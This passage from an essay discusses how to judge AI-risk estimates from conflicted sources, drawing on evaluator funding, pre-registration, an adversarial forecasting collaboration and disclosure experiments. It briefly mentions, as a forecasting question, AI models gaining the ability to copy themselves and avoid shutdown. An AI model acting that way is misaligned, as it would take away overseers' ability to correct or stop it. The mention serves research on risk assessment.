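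Under a similar scheme for AI, developers would pay into a common fund. A public body would assign evaluators to models, pay them a fixed fee and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The fee would have to cover a thorough evaluation, and the evaluators would need access to the strongest version of each model, even if only the developer's staff and partners use it. The AI Security Institute's first published results for Claude Mythos Preview came from a weaker version.

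The scheme would be harder to run for AI than for smoke and waste water. An auditor in Gujarat compared a reading with a legal limit, and a second team could check the reading with the same kind of instrument. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about a model because they chose different tests, or agree because they used the same test and it missed a danger. Evaluators paid from a public fund would also still have an interest in finding a large threat, since that would justify the fund.

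### Deciding before the results are known

Vendors and developers could give up much of their freedom to tilt a result by committing to their methods in advance. Before collecting a year's data, a vendor could publish its definition of an AI-assisted attack, its rule for unclear cases and the date it will release the figure, whatever the result. That would stop it from changing the definition to suit the figure or quietly dropping a dull result. The researchers who tested AI help for novices in a laboratory committed to their main comparison in this way.

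Committing to a definition in advance doesn't help if the definition is too broad. An outside group with different interests could review it before anyone knows which side it will favour. Forecasts also need a number, a deadline and a named source for judging the outcome, so that somebody can score them.

### What happens when opponents work together

People who disagree about AI risk can also try to find out why. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views jointly look for evidence that would change their minds. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, compares 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 AI experts who were concerned about catastrophe. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

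The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

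The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The gap between a typical pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to reduce it by roughly 5%, to about 21.5. This is an average over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one was, so a surprising answer could move them much more.

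The two sides disagreed about how quickly the world would change. Both expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the question covered a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, their medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

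The organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of working for a particular institution. The project's funder, Open Philanthropy, also helped to find the concerned participants. Even so, the project suggests that discussion alone won't correct a large difference in long-run estimates. A vendor and a university team arguing over last year's ransomware attacks might come closer to agreement, because they could check the same case files. If they still disagreed, they could tell readers which cases they disagreed about.

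### Disclosure can backfire

Many journals and regulators require people to declare their conflicts of interest. Readers then know which direction of bias to suspect, but disclosure can also change the advice itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflict was disclosed, and that the people they advised generally didn't discount the advice enough.

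Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment. Students acting as advisers examined jars of coins up close and suggested a value to other students, the estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away. The estimators were paid more for accuracy. So was one group of advisers, while the other two groups were paid more if the final estimate was high. The advice form mentioned this incentive in only one of those two groups.

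| How advisers earned money | Average advice |
|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 |
| High estimates, undisclosed | $20.16 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Compared with advisers who had no conflict, those with an undisclosed conflict gave advice $3.68 higher, and those with a disclosed conflict gave advice $7.68 higher. A reader who had correctly learned to subtract $3.68 would still have estimated $4 too high once disclosure began. Cain suggests that disclosure may raise the advice because advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or because they feel free to exaggerate after giving fair warning.

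Later results are mixed. Sunita Sah repeated a similar experiment by the same team, on house prices, and again found that disclosure made advice more biased. But in other experiments, Sah found that disclosure made advice less biased in some settings. In a review of this work, *The paradox of disclosure* (2023), Sah concludes that disclosure reminds advisers of their profession's norms, so it improves advice where those norms put the client first and worsens it where they favour profit.

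*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that the experiments in which disclosure worked made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot. Some advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value and gave advice outside it, so anyone who later saw the answer could tell they had lied. Cain co-wrote the research that those experiments challenge, but the objection applies well to AI risk. An analyst who reports that AI "enabled" 40% of attacks can nearly always defend the figure, and probably believes it. Reputation may not solve the problem. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect and found that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse, though disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

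Disclosure can also have no visible effect. In a trial at the Cleveland Clinic that Sah describes, some patients received a letter before an appointment about their doctor's payments from industry. Of these patients, 57% later knew about the payments, but they trusted their doctors as much as other patients did. Sah recommends that a third party make the disclosure, and that people see it before they get the advice. In one experiment, 84% of people followed bad advice when the adviser told them in person about a conflict of interest, compared with 52% when they learned of it from someone else. Much of that difference arose because people didn't want to offend the adviser, which is less of a problem for someone reading a report alone.

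Researchers should still disclose conflicts of interest. Readers could have judged the MIT ransomware paper more easily if it had mentioned the professors' seats on Safe Security's board. But an institution that requires disclosure and does nothing else may get more biased estimates than before.

### When correction makes things worse

Readers who know about a conflict of interest can overreact and reject good advice because of who gave it, which Sah calls a "disclosure penalty". With AI risk, the conflicted source is often also the only one that has seen the evidence. If the vendor's investigators in the example had recovered the attackers' tools and correctly concluded from them that AI was involved in 40% of attacks, subtracting a tilt of 0.5 made the vendor's estimate worse. The true value would lie outside even the widened interval of 11% to 35%.

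Ignoring the vendor's estimate is a stronger assumption than it seems. The other two estimates average about 15%, and to get that answer with the vendor included, we would have to assume that it inflates the odds almost fourfold. It's usually better to keep a doubtful source and increase its uncertainty, especially for developers, who have incentives both to overstate and to understate risk. It would be better still for an outsider to inspect the private evidence.

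Balanced panels have a similar weakness. Averaging the log-odds of one vendor and one critic gives about 19%, which is right only if they are wrong by equal amounts in opposite directions. Like house effects, the average also depends on who is included, so adding a second vendor who also says 40% would raise it to 25%. Larger panels may not fix this, even if their members share no tilt. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' errors include so many extreme values that averaging more forecasts may not make the average more stable.

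A mixed panel is still useful if its members explain their estimates and the organiser publishes each group's answers separately. Readers can then see the disagreement, which a single average would hide.

### Reading one new estimate

Suppose that a vendor publishes a new figure of 40% for the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI, with a standard error of 0.3 in log-odds. A reader with half an hour could do the following:

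1. Write down what the vendor counted, in which group of victims, over what period and against what baseline. If this isn't the question you need answered, look for another estimate before adjusting this one.
2. Find out who employed and paid the assessors, and decide which answer would have suited them. If you can't tell, assume no tilt but more uncertainty.
3. Check whether the vendor chose its definition before seeing the data, and whether it has published the same measure every year.
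4. Look for evidence that only the vendor could have, and for any outsider who has examined it. If someone has, reduce the adjustment.
5. Adjust the figure and widen its range. With a tilt of +0.5, uncertain by 0.6, the vendor's 40% becomes about 29%, with a range of roughly 10% to 60%.
6. Compare it with an estimate of the same quantity from someone with a different interest, and check that the two don't rely on the same data.
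7. Work out how large the tilt would have to be to change your decision. If no plausible tilt would change it, act. Otherwise, wait for better evidence if waiting is cheap, or choose the option that would do least harm if the estimate is wrong.
8. Note the vendor's next prediction and its deadline, and check it when the date arrives.
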